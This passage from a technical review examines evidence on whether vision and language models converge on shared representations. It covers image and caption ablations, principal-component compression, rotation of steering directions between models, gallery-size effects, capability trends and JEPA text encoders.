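He and colleagues changed 1,000 COCO photographs in four ways and recalculated linear predictivity each time. Two of the changes, converting to greyscale and rotating by 15 degrees, affected only appearance. The other two removed content, using existing maps that label what each pixel shows. One kept only foreground objects, such as people and cars, and the other kept only the background, such as grass and walls.

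The table gives t-values from paired tests across eight pairs of models, together with those for the caption changes in the previous section. A positive value means scores fell, and an asterisk marks a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The main language models are BLOOM and OpenLLaMA, and the added ones are Qwen, Phi-3 and SmolLM.

| Change | Image predicted from text, main | Text predicted from image, main | Image predicted from text, added | Text predicted from image, added |
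|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | −0.8 | −1.3 | 8.1* | 2.7* |
| Rotation | −1.8 | −3.1* | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| Objects only | 3.4* | 7.3* | 21.4* | 5.6* |
| Background only | 10.1* | 11.7* | 12.8* | 12.2* |
| Nouns only | No significant drop | 3.6* | 6.3* | 5.4* |
| Nouns and verbs | No significant drop | 5.4* | 3.6* | 3.7* |
| Scrambled words | No significant drop | 22.8* | 8.9* | 9.8* |

With the main models, neither change of appearance lowered the scores, and rotation raised them in one direction. Removing content lowered them in both directions, and keeping only the background lowered them more than keeping only the objects. That makes sense, since a picture of an empty street no longer matches the description "a man riding a bike".

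With the added families of language models, unlike the main ones, removing colour lowered the scores slightly but significantly in both directions. He and colleagues suggest that this is because captions mention colours and these models are sensitive to them. The lack of an effect in the main models is weaker evidence than it seems that colour doesn't matter, because DINOv2's training includes greyscale copies of pictures and rewards the network for treating them like the originals.

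Part of the drop in alignment may occur because a cut-out object on a blank background is an unusual input for a network trained on whole photographs. Blanking out a random region of the same size would have been a useful control. When He and colleagues used CKA instead of linear predictivity, the drop was no longer significant for images showing only the object, but it was still significant for images showing only the background. The evidence that foreground objects matter is therefore stronger than the evidence that their surroundings do.

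Like the caption tests, these used the second-to-last layer of each network, which is later than the best depth for most text models.

He and colleagues also tested finer distinctions than deleting the cyclist from a picture of a cyclist. In the Pick-a-Pic dataset, people chose between two AI-generated pictures for the same prompt. Over 1,000 prompts, the preferred pictures aligned better with the prompts than the rejected ones did (t = 19.8 for predicting images and 10.2 for predicting text). COCO captions that CLIP rates as close matches to their photographs also aligned better with them than low-rated captions did. He and colleagues conclude that the agreement is fine-grained and tracks human judgement.

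The data don't fully support that conclusion. A rejected picture may lack something the prompt names, such as the bear in "a bear in a hat", and then agreement about broad categories is enough to favour the other picture. The scores are also averages over a whole group of pictures, so they don't show that the models favour the preferred picture within each pair.

### How many directions the agreement needs

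Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a layer's vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. A researcher can keep only the first few directions and score the layers again to see how many the agreement depends on.

Herbst and colleagues compressed the vectors of DINOv2 and several language models on WIT by keeping only some of their directions. About 100 directions preserved most of the mutual k-NN score, although the language models' vectors have 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions. For most models, keeping the directions that account for 40% of the variance was enough, and the score sometimes rose slightly. The discarded directions seem to contain mainly variation that the other model doesn't share. Much stronger compression made the score collapse. On DOCCI, which has long captions, the models needed a larger share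 of the variance, but 100 directions were still roughly enough.

The reduction to 100 directions is smaller than it would appear from the vectors' number of dimensions. After centring, 1,024 items can vary in at most 1,023 directions, so 100 is about a tenth of the maximum for this sample.

*Back into Plato's Cave* reports a much smaller number for RSA. The experiment compared DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with 500-word captions written by Gemini. RSA was 0.75 with only three directions kept in each model, and it fell as more were added back, reaching 0.55 with all of them.

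Noise in the later directions is unlikely to explain this result. For each model, Koepke and colleagues correlated the distances from the top three directions with the distances from its full vectors. The correlation was only about 0.7, so the other directions have a large influence on how each model orders the pictures. That influence is similar in models of the same kind, since adding the remaining directions lowered RSA by only 0.02 between two vision models and by 0.003 between two language models. The later directions thus contain structure that is shared more within each kind of model than between the two kinds.

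Other language models showed the same pattern as OpenLLaMA. Each of 12 models was scored once on single pictures and once on class averages, and RSA peaked at three directions in 23 of the 24 cases. RSA was lower with the full vectors than at the peak, by 0.10 to 0.25 for single pictures and by 0.05 to 0.08 for class averages.

CKA fell by only 0.01 in the same experiment because of how it weights directions. It compares every direction of one model with every direction of the other, and weights each comparison by the product of the two directions' variances. If the first direction has ten times the variance of another in both models, it counts a hundred times as much. The top three directions accounted for 27% of the variance in one model and 31% in the other, but 80% of the weight in CKA.

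The numbers 3 and 100 are compatible. Three directions can separate animals from vehicles, which determines the order of many distances, but they can't determine which ten of 1,024 pictures are closest to a teddy bear. Mutual k-NN collapses under strong compression, which shows that the shared structure includes more than a few contrasts. The number three may also partly reflect the makeup of ImageNet, where about 400 of the 1,000 classes are animals.

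### Rotating one model's vectors into another

If two spaces differed only in their axes, a rotation would turn one into the other. Murphy and Brostow tested a version of this idea in November 2026, using the directions that influence a network's output instead of the vectors it computes for its inputs.

As in their comparison of language models, each word or image class has a direction at a chosen layer that most raises its score. To compute it, let J be the table of how much each number in the final layer changes when each number at the chosen layer changes slightly, averaged over many inputs. Let u be the vector the network uses to score one word or class at its output. The direction is then

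v = Jᵀu

The set of all these directions is the model's J-space.

The image models were 19 vision transformers that had learned to sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 numbered classes without any text. Murphy and Brostow paired each with 23 language models, for 437 pairs. For each pair, they fitted a rotation on nearly 600 class names and tested it on 120 others, after excluding close relatives of the test classes from the fitting set. They then rotated the language model's direction for a test class and added it to the image model's internal representation of every patch in 500 photographs.

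The score of the intended class rose by 3.1 units on the natural-log scale relative to the other classes, which multiplies its odds by about 20. A rotation fitted on shuffled names raised the score by 0.06. The reverse transfer, from image model to language model, also raised it by 3.1, and both directions worked for all 437 pairs.

A rotation preserves every angle, whereas a general linear map can also stretch and skew the space. The best linear map did only slightly better than the rotation, with a rise of 3.7 in each direction of transfer, so the rotation achieved 84 to 85% of its effect. The receiving model's own direction for the class produced a much larger rise, 13.5 in the image models and 15.7 in the language models, and the rotation reached only 23% and 20% of that. Most of the receiving model's own effect therefore didn't transfer with either map.

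The content that transfers is also mostly broad. About two-thirds of the intended class's rise in the image models was shared with its sibling classes in WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, so pushing a picture towards one breed of dog mainly pushes it towards dogs in general. Some finer content did transfer, since the intended class rose more than all its siblings in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance.

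Directions from a relative depth of 0.87 in the language models went into the image models at 0.73. For the reverse transfer, image vectors from 0.73 went into the language models at 0.53. Murphy and Brostow fixed these depths before seeing any steering results, so the depths don't show where transfer works best. They also tried 0.87 in the image models, where the linear map's effect was 3.9, compared with 3.7 at 0.73. This small difference is compatible with a broad range of suitable late layers, as in the grids for ordinary vectors.

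The result doesn't extend to DINOv2 and DINOv3, which supply most of the other evidence on alignment. These models have no classes of their own, so Murphy and Brostow trained a simple classifier on top of each. Neighbour overlap with the language models, corrected for chance, was 0.215 in the models' ordinary vectors but 0.140 in J-space, lower than the 0.174 for the same networks with random weights in all their blocks. Agreement in J-space seems to need training towards meaningful outputs. People chose the 1,000 output classes for the ImageNet classifiers, so those classifiers' agreement with language models is weaker evidence of independently discovered categories than DINOv2's agreement is.

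Models that have learned from pictures and text together respond much more strongly. Qwen3-VL, an Alibaba model that answers questions about images, received a rotated "elephant minus dog" direction in one half of a picture with a dog on each side. In 92% of tests of this kind, it reported the new object only in that half. On whole pictures, rotated directions from language models worked 87% of the time, while rotated GloVe vectors, built only from counts of which words occur near each other, worked 51% of the time. So simple word statistics contain a good part of the structure needed to make the model report an elephant instead of a dog.

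### Yardsticks for a score

A mutual k-NN of 0.14 or 0.3 is easier to judge beside scores from other pairs of models. Herbst and colleagues used untrained networks as the baseline, which is stricter than using shuffled captions because random weights preserve some of the similarity among inputs. Two dark photographs, for example, usually stay closer to each other than to a bright one. An experiment by Murphy and Brostow gives an idea of how much similarity can survive. They reset every block in ten language models to random weights but kept the trained vectors for scoring words. Agreement in J-space, measured with an unbiased form of CKA, was still 0.57, compared with 0.78 for the trained models.

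The usual ceiling is the agreement between two good models of the same kind, which is about 0.5 on WIT. DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B reach at most a little over a quarter of that on the same dataset. The gap is smaller on COCO and DOCCI, which have cleaner captions and where the best separately trained pairs score above 0.3.

The ceiling, which is the score between pairs of vision models, also depends on the gallery. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports 0.48 to 0.68 when the gallery has one picture from each ImageNet class, and 0.73 to 0.82 when it has twenty from each. With twenty, a picture's nearest neighbours in every model are other pictures of the same class. With only one, the neighbours have to come from other classes, and vision models differ more in which classes they place close together.

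CLIP and SigLIP 2 were trained on images and text together, yet on COCO and DOCCI their image and text encoders align less closely with each other than DINOv2 and DINOv3 do with two text models trained for search, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and NV-Embed-v2. The order of the systems stayed the same when Herbst and colleagues varied k from 1 to 100.

This doesn't mean that separate training connects pictures and words better. CLIP's training pulls each picture towards its own caption, so CLIP can find the right caption for a new picture directly. A separately trained pair can't do that without further work, however similar its neighbour lists are. CLIP isn't directly trained to arrange pictures in any particular way relative to each other, which is what mutual k-NN measures. The two text models are also much larger than CLIP's text encoder.

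Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B scores higher than all of these, reaching 0.445 on DOCCI. This shows that DOCCI's pictures and captions have enough in common for agreement near 0.5, even though they don't contain the same information. Two language models, by comparison, read exactly the same caption. The separately trained pairs fall short partly because the two models in each give weight to different aspects of a scene. Joint training can teach the image side to ignore what captions leave out, but nothing in DINOv2's training encourages this.

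### What happens in a gallery of 15 million

Koepke and colleagues wanted to find closer neighbours than 1,024 Wikipedia pictures can offer. They kept the same 1,024 queries but searched a million image-text pairs from WIT, then 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. They removed repeated pictures and captions before searching.

For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, mutual k-NN at k = 10 fell from 0.135 in the small gallery to 0.008 in the largest. The average number of shared neighbours per query therefore fell from 1.35 out of ten to 0.08, or about one for every 12 queries. At k = 1, the score fell from 0.058 to 0.001. However, the score stayed level when k was set to 1% of the gallery, which is 150,000 neighbours per query in the largest gallery.

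The teddy bear shows how this can happen. A set of 1,024 pictures may contain only one other toy, which would be the nearest neighbour in both models. A set of 15 million contains thousands of teddy bears. The nearest ones in the image model might be dark bears slumped against furniture, while those in the text model might be bears whose captions mention a hat and a ping pong paddle. Both sets of neighbours are closer matches than the single toy was, but they no longer overlap.

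Scores on most measures of this kind fall as the gallery grows, so the image-text score needs to be compared with scores between models of the same kind. At k = 1, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored 0.59 to 0.62 against each other in WIT galleries of up to a million, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored 0.35 to 0.45. The score between DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which were trained by different methods, also fell much less than the image-text score. Scores between models of the same kind fell by half at most, while the image-text score fell about fiftyfold. The image-text drop also appeared with larger models, with Gemma and Mistral as the text model, and with CLIP as the image model. Video-text and audio-text pairs showed a similar drop in galleries of up to 100,000.

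These controls show that the measure doesn't collapse by itself. They are less useful for explaining why images and text diverge, because the two language models receive identical captions and the two vision models receive identical pictures. Koepke and colleagues partly addressed this by having Gemini write new captions, averaging 478 words, for the million WIT pictures. Scores were higher throughout but still fell as the gallery grew. A closer control would give the same language model two descriptions of each picture, written independently by two people. If neighbour overlap between those two sets fell just as fast, the cause would be differences in the descriptions' content rather than differences between vision and language models.

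A simple calculation shows what the drop implies. Suppose two models agree only on which of several equally large categories an item belongs to, and order the items within each category independently. If a category contains a share c of the gallery, both neighbour lists come from the same c × n items, so

expected overlap = k/(c × n)

A score of 0.135 with k = 10 and n = 1,024 corresponds to c = 0.07, or about 14 categories. With k at 1% of the gallery, the formula gives 0.14 at every size, which explains the flat line. With k fixed at 10 and a gallery of 15 million items, it gives 0.000009. The measured score of 0.008 is almost 900 times higher, so the models must agree on finer distinctions than a dozen or so broad categories.

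How much finer the agreement is depends on how many of the shared neighbours are near-duplicates. If the models agreed perfectly on 1,000 equal categories but on nothing finer, the score would be 0.0007. The measured score is about 12 times that, but Koepke and colleagues found that most of the shared neighbours in the larger galleries were near-duplicates their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. If nine in ten were near-duplicates, the rest would account for 0.0008, close to the score for 1,000 categories. This is only a rough guide, because real categories differ in size and agreement on them is imperfect. It does suggest that the models could agree on something like kinds of object while differing on most of what distinguishes one example from another.

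Relative to chance, the agreement is stronger in the larger gallery. A score of 0.135 is about 14 times the chance level for 1,024 items, and 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million. *Back into Plato's Cave* argues that this is irrelevant, because identical representations would share their neighbours at every gallery size. That is a fair objection to the claim that models share one representation, but it doesn't count against the weaker claim that they share some fine structure.

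### Broad categories or local neighbourhoods

Gröger et al. and Koepke et al. describe the same agreement in nearly opposite terms. After correcting for chance and for the search over layers, Gröger et al. found that neighbour-based measures still showed clear agreement between vision and language models, but global measures such as CKA largely stopped rising with model size. They proposed that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis after Aristotle's work on relations, in contrast to Plato's ideal forms.

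*Back into Plato's Cave* replies that these neighbourhoods aren't local. The calibrated tests also used about 1,000 items and k = 10, so a "neighbourhood" was the closest 1% of a sparse gallery. On this reading, the models share broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. The paper compares them to animals with different *Umwelten*, Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular species perceives it.

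The two readings lead to different predictions. If the shared neighbourhoods are strongly local, closer candidates should replace more distant ones in both models together as the gallery becomes denser, and overlap at small k should survive. If only categories are shared, overlap should survive only when k grows with the gallery, and agreement should be poor among pictures of the same class. The gallery experiment favours the category reading on whether overlap survives at small k. In the same experiment, the capability trend largely vanishes at k = 10 in a gallery of a million.

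On the second point, the evidence is less favourable to the category reading than *Back into Plato's Cave* suggests. The paper calculated RSA separately inside each ImageNet class, so that dogs of one breed were compared only with one another. Agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85% as high as agreement between vision models, well above the 51 to 58% for all pictures together. For class averages, RSA was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models, or 84%. Measured against what vision models achieve, then, the order within classes matches about as well as the order of the classes themselves. (A high percentage could still go with a modest absolute score if vision models agree less about the order within a class.)

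The low figure for all pictures together must have another source. In a sample with 15 pictures from each of 1,000 classes, fewer than one pair in 1,000 comes from a single class. Global RSA therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons between pictures of different things, such as whether a beagle on a beach is closer to a lighthouse or to a sofa. Backgrounds, lighting and pose can affect these comparisons, and image and text models may weight them differently. Averaging over a class removes most of these features of individual pictures, which would explain why agreement is much better for class averages.

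Murphy and Brostow ran a separate test with 161 ImageNet class names. In J-space, the neighbour overlap between their image classifiers and language models was 0.245 after correction for chance. The overlap fell to 0.068 when they shuffled the names only within categories, which preserves any agreement about the categories themselves. Broad categories alone therefore account for little of the agreement about which classes are neighbours. The test used supervised classifiers and compared whole classes, so agreement about individual pictures could still be poor.

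*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* takes a third position, that models share relations but share distances much less. The paper found the same pattern in video-text pairs and with a second distance measure that follows the local shape of the data. But its global measure mostly repeats nearest-neighbour links, so the paper has little bearing on whether agreement holds in a dense gallery.

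"Local" and "coarse" are both relative to the number and variety of items, and a single score at k = 10 can't distinguish between them. Plotting overlap at every k would be more informative. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that two models have the same neighbours at every k exactly when they agree on every comparison of the form "is the bear closer to the doll or to the road?", provided that no distances from an item are tied. Plotting this curve for a large gallery, with near-duplicates thoroughly removed, would show the neighbourhood size at which pictures and captions stop agreeing. Repeating it at several pairs of layers would also show whether finer agreement peaks at the same depth as broad agreement.

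## Whether agreement grows with model size and language ability

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that representations converge as models improve, so better models should agree more. A mutual k-NN score of 0.14 between two good models supports the hypothesis if weaker models score 0.05, but counts against it if weaker models also score 0.14.

### The 2024 result

Huh and colleagues compared language models from three families (BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with vision transformers (MAE, DINOv2, CLIP, CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, and image classifiers). The standard comparison covers all 204 pairings of 12 language models and 17 vision transformers. Each pair's score is its best-layer mutual k-NN on 1,024 WIT items.

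The main measure of language ability was how well a model predicts ordinary web text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/4, its loss on that token is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the token is four bytes long, or about four English letters, the loss is 0.5 bits per byte. The language score is 1 minus the average loss in bits per byte over 4 million tokens, so better predictors score higher.

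Alignment rose roughly linearly with this score. Better vision models also aligned more closely with language models. With DINOv2 as the image model, alignment was linearly related to results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, results stayed low until alignment was fairly high and then climbed steeply.

The 204 pairs behind this capability trend contain closer to 12 independent observations, because a language model that happens to suit WIT's captions scores higher with all 17 vision models at once. Size, ability and training data also vary together. The larger models in a family are also the better ones, and training text differs between families. BLOOMZ, for example, is multilingual but is compared with the others on English captions.

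### The same 204 pairs after calibration

Larger language models tend to be wider and deeper, and both width and depth can raise alignment scores by chance. The layers in the 204 pairs range in width from about 200 to 8,192 numbers. Gröger and colleagues therefore recalculated the trend with scores calibrated against shuffled captions. For each measure, they correlated alignment with the models' ranking by language performance.

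| Measure | Scale | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Global | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Global | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN | Local | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |
| CKNNA | Local | About 0.87 | About 0.87 |

(Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating one set of vectors onto the other as closely as possible.)

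Gröger and colleagues conclude that calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase with model size, but a correlation of 0.45 does not justify so strong a conclusion. If the 12 language models are the independent observations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.81, which includes both no trend and a strong one. For shared neighbours, the correlation is 0.85, with an interval from about 0.54 to 0.96. So in these models the trend in shared neighbours is well supported, while the trend in overall arrangement is uncertain and weaker than in the raw scores.

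*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* replied in September 2026 that global structure converges too. Unlike mutual k-NN, CKA is global and depends on distances, and either difference could explain why its trend weakened. The paper's global measure, the overlap between minimum spanning trees, ignores distances. After calibration, this overlap generally rose with model size within each language-model family and tended to be higher for larger vision models.

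The distinction is good, but the tree score mostly repeats mutual k-NN, so its trend is largely the same. Calibrated RSA would be a better test.

The paper also tested whether the trend holds when shared neighbours count only to the extent that their distances match. The trend flattened as the required match became stricter, and tests within model families confirmed the weakening for both language and vision models. Some of that flattening is probably noise. With a mutual k-NN of 0.1, the 1,024 items have about 1,000 shared neighbours in total. At a tolerance of τ = 0.01, about 6% of the score remains, equivalent to about 60 fully matched neighbours, and at the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, the equivalent is less than one. Scores that depend on so few matches vary almost at random from model to model, which would hide any trend, so the results at looser tolerances are more informative.

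### Newer language models and the old line

*Back into Plato's Cave* tested whether the trend among the 2024 study's models continues in later ones. It used the original WIT sample, DINOv2 and 55 language models, from BLOOMZ to recent releases. It fitted a line to the models from the 2024 study and extended it to newer models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the old set, on at least one test.

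The result is an R², which compares the line's errors with those of a very simple guess:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the old line) / (squared error of guessing the newer models' average)

A value of 1 means the line predicts every newer model perfectly, 0 means it predicts no better than the average, and a negative value means it predicts worse than the average.

| Test of language ability | R² of the old line on newer models |
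|---|---|
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag (everyday continuations) | 0.30 |
| ARC, GSM8K, MMLU and LogiQA2 (science, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic) | −1.75 to −0.58 |
| The same four, without instruction-tuned or reasoning-trained models | −5.11 to −1.34 |

On the four knowledge and reasoning tests, the newer models score higher than the older ones, but their alignment levels off instead of continuing to rise with score. On the two tests closest to next-token prediction, the older models' trend partly continues.

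A negative R² shows that the line predicts poorly, but not how large its errors are. If the line overestimates every newer model's score by the same amount, b, and is as accurate as the average score once b is subtracted, R² is −(b/s)², where s is the standard deviation of the newer models' scores. A value of −1.75 then means that b is 1.3 times s. If s is 0.01 on the mutual k-NN scale, the line overestimates by only 0.013. Restricting the test to strong models probably makes s small, so even a modest overestimate can produce a very negative R². The values may also be lower without the instruction-tuned models because the remaining models' scores are more alike.

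The levelling off may mean that alignment has stopped growing, or that reasoning tests no longer track the ability that matters for it. Recent training data includes far more mathematics and question answering, which can raise a model's GSM8K score without changing how it represents image captions. Leaving out instruction-tuned models only partly addresses this, because developers also include such material in the initial training. The positive R² for Wikitext and HellaSwag favours the second explanation, but recent models score close to the top of the scale on both tests and differ little. With calibrated RSA or CKA, the earlier trend fails on these two tests as well, so any continuing trend is limited to shared neighbours.

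Gallery size also affects the trend. When Koepke and colleagues searched for ten neighbours among a million WIT items, the differences between language models narrowed and the trend disappeared. It returned when they raised the number of neighbours to 10,000, or 1% of the gallery. Better language models therefore agree more with DINOv2 about which broad region of the gallery an item belongs to, but hardly more about its closest matches.

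This comparison would be more convincing with a correlation for each gallery size. All scores at k = 10 are much lower in the large gallery, so the differences between them would shrink even if the models kept their order. For example, if two models' scores fell from 0.10 and 0.15 in the small gallery to 0.010 and 0.015 in the large one, the gap would shrink from 0.05 to 0.005. A plot could then look flat even though the better model still scored 50% higher.

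### Why a correlation can survive when the line fails

Herbst and colleagues found more support for a link between alignment and language ability in 21 language models from the BLOOMZ, Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families. They measured each model's best-layer mutual k-NN alignment with DINOv3 on several caption sets and correlated it with test results.

| Language test | Captions | Correlation (r) | p-value |
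|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | WIT | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | CC3M | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| MMLU | DOCCI | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| MMLU | DOCCI, shortened to about 10% | 0.59 | 0.005 |
| ARC | DOCCI | 0.73 | 0.0002 |
| GSM8K | DOCCI | Not significant | |

Calibration did not change the DOCCI correlations for MMLU and ARC. Herbst and colleagues conclude that alignment still grows with language ability in newer models, as long as the captions are clean and informative.

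This doesn't contradict the failed extrapolation. A correlation over all models measures whether better models tend to align more, while an extrapolation tests whether new models follow the trend set by older ones. An invented example with eight models shows the difference.

| | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 85 |
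| Alignment | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Across all eight models, the correlation (r) is 0.77. A line fitted to the four older models predicts agreement of 0.160 to 0.175 for the four newer ones, but they average 0.15, and the line's R² on them is −3.4. Among the newer models alone, the correlation is exactly zero. A strong overall correlation can therefore come entirely from the older models and the gap between the two generations.

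The 21 models include BLOOMZ, so the same thing could be happening on DOCCI. Showing that the trend persists for newer models would require correlating the newer models alone, or fitting a line to the older ones on DOCCI and extending it. The extrapolation test has so far used only WIT, whose Wikipedia captions are the poorest of these datasets. Running it on DOCCI would show whether alignment has levelled off or is still growing but WIT's captions are too poor to show it.

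It is also uncertain how much captions affect the trend. With 21 models, the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, at about 0.04 to 0.74 for WIT, −0.19 to 0.62 for CC3M and 0.32 to 0.85 for DOCCI. Using the same models on each dataset makes the comparison somewhat more precise than these intervals indicate, but the lack of independence between models from one family makes it less precise. It is also unclear which property of the captions would be responsible. CC3M's captions here are machine-written and free of Wikipedia's oddities, yet they gave the weakest correlation. DOCCI's correlation mostly remained after its captions were heavily shortened, though even the shortest may still be as long as 35 words. The amount of visual detail in the captions fits this pattern better than their tidiness does, but the datasets also contain different pictures.

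Any trend with capability may be small when alignment is measured by RSA. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, six language models from different families had an RSA of 0.94 to 0.98 with one another when the comparison covered only captions from the same ImageNet class. If the models all arrange the captions in nearly the same way, their RSA scores with DINOv2 are less likely to differ much, although a caption's nearest neighbours can still differ from model to model.

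The lack of correlation with GSM8K is easier to explain. Herbst and colleagues suggest that MMLU and ARC depend on knowledge of the world, which pictures also reflect, while arithmetic mostly doesn't. In the 2024 models, all these abilities improved together, so GSM8K scores appeared to be connected with alignment. More specialised mathematics training since then could have ended that correlation.

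The choice of layer also affects the trend. For ARC, alignment at the final layers generally predicted test results less well than alignment at the best layers, so a study that used only final layers would probably underestimate the trend.

All of these tests need a model's internal vectors, so they cover only models with downloadable weights. Whether the strongest commercial models follow the same pattern is unknown outside the companies that own them.

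### A small text encoder that outscores 70-billion-parameter models

Every language model in these trends learned by predicting the next token. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) changed that objective but kept the network and the texts the same. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns to give similar vectors to two inputs that belong together. An extra term in the objective keeps the vectors spread out, since otherwise the network could give every input the same vector.

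The choice of which inputs to pair matters. The paper's "good views" are two different texts about the same image, while its "bad views" are two damaged copies of one text.

The paper proves that, under ideal conditions, good views make separately trained image and text encoders converge. The argument has three steps.

1. Suppose every state of the world has its own pictures and captions. A text encoder's vector for a caption is then, in effect, a vector for the state that the caption describes, and the same goes for an image encoder.
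2. The training objective depends only on those vectors and on which states the training pairs connect. The words and pixels no longer appear in it.
3. If the image pairs and text pairs connect the same states equally often, both encoders are solving the same problem. If that problem has only one solution apart from rotations, they must learn the same arrangement.

A rotation doesn't change nearest neighbours, so mutual k-NN would be 1. Real captions violate the first assumption because they leave things out. The theorem also assumes perfect training on unlimited data, but it still helps explain why next-token prediction might align less well. That objective connects the beginning of a text with its continuation, and both share the author's vocabulary and style as well as the subject. Some of the network's capacity then goes to wording, which has no counterpart in a picture.

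Balestriero and LeCun checked this on Flickr photographs with five captions each. They estimated how much of a text vector depends on the scene rather than the particular caption. Over the 32 leading directions, the scene's share was 0.80 with good views, 0.66 with bad views and 0.61 with next-token prediction.

They then trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters on 900 million samples of text from web images and measured its agreement with DINOv2 on WIT.

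| Text model | Parameters | Training objective | Mutual k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text JEPA, good views | 109 million | Match two texts about one image | 0.184 |
| Same network and texts | 109 million | Predict the next token | 0.111 |
| Same network and texts | 109 million | Match two damaged copies of one text | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | Predict the next token | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | Predict the next token | 0.118 |
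| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | Predict the next token | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | Predict the next token | 0.151 |

The small encoder also scored higher than the two largest language models on 5,000 COCO pairs (0.161 compared with 0.108 and 0.113) and on an unbiased form of CKA (0.507 compared with 0.418 and 0.380). Changing only the objective, from next-token prediction to good views, raised mutual k-NN on WIT by 0.073. Going from Qwen2.5-3B to the 72B model, which is 24 times as large, raised it by 0.029. The 7B model scored slightly below the 3B model.

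The experiments also tested size directly. With good views and texts from about 2 million images, encoders of 33 million and 109 million parameters scored 0.108 and 0.109. With texts from 50 million images, they scored 0.125 and 0.116. Tripling the size made no useful difference, but more training did help. In a separate series with the smaller encoder, going from 5 million to 80 million samples raised the score from 0.078 to 0.132.

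These results suggest that high alignment doesn't require the language ability measured on the horizontal axis of the 2024 plot. The text JEPA can't write a sentence and has no next-token score, so it can't be placed on that axis. The capability trend describes how next-token models improve, and it may reflect how gradually next-token training leads a model to represent scenes.

### How much of the gain comes from the objective

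The training texts make the comparison with 70-billion-parameter models harder to interpret than it appears in the table. Each web image came with its original alt-text, the short description that accompanies a picture on a web page, and two captions generated by an image captioner that uses a CLIP encoder. So although the text JEPA never received images, two-thirds of its training texts were descriptions that a vision model generated from them.

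On WIT, with texts from about 2 million images, good views that used the captioner's texts scored 0.107, while bad views of the alt-text alone scored 0.055. When a text-only language model's paraphrases of the alt-text replaced the captioner's texts, the score was 0.060, so most of the advantage over bad views disappeared.

Even when the texts were identical, the effect of the objective depended on what the pairs contained. These scores are for the 33-million-parameter encoder on texts from 50 million images.

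| Training texts | Good views | Bad views |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-text and two machine captions | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Two machine captions only | 0.096 | 0.092 |

Good views had a large advantage only when alt-text was included, and barely helped with machine captions alone. A plausible reason is that alt-text often names things, as WIT's captions do, while the captioner describes what is visible. Pairing "Poolbeg generating station" with a description of a brick building and tall chimneys teaches a text encoder what the named building looks like, which pairing two descriptions of it would not do.

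The training objective can also matter when people write the captions. When Balestriero and LeCun trained on human Flickr captions and tested on other Flickr pictures, mutual k-NN with DINOv2 was 0.232 for good views, 0.132 for bad views and 0.122 for next-token prediction. Here, too, the good-view encoder had information that ordinary text lacks, namely which captions belong to the same picture. Giving the next-token model pairs of captions of the same picture raised its score only to 0.132, so it made much less use of that information.

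Results also varied between training runs. The 0.184 score is the average of three runs. A fourth, with a stronger setting for the term that spreads vectors out, reached 0.121. The average of all four is 0.168, still above Qwen2.5-72B's score, but the fourth run's score is below it.

### One family from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters

Sun and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison by size, because their Qwen3.5 models belong to one generation. They fitted a linear map from image vectors to text vectors instead of using mutual k-NN. They then calculated the matching error, which is the share of candidates that lie closer to a mapped item than its true match does. An error of 0.05 means about 50 of 1,000 candidates are closer. For medical images, they tested how well the mapped vectors reveal findings such as an enlarged heart, using AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

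| Data | Measure | Qwen3.5 0.8B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k photographs and captions | Matching error (lower is better) | 0.094 | 0.061 |
| COCO photographs and captions | Matching error (lower is better) | 0.056 | 0.036 |
| Clotho sound recordings and captions | Matching error (lower is better) | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Chest CT scans and reports | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.742 | 0.739 |
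| Chest X-rays and reports | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.787 | 0.760 |

Making the language model 34 times as large reduced the error by about a third on photographs and a quarter on sounds, but did not reduce it on medical reports. This may be because radiology reports are formulaic, so a small model already separates the findings, and the hard part is recognising them in the scan.

On every dataset, a text encoder of about 110 million parameters matched or outperformed the 27-billion-parameter model. These small encoders were trained to produce one vector for a whole text, so the result agrees with the JEPA experiments, which used a different measure. Size helps a next-token model on everyday captions, but a model trained with a different objective can do as well with less than 1% of the parameters.

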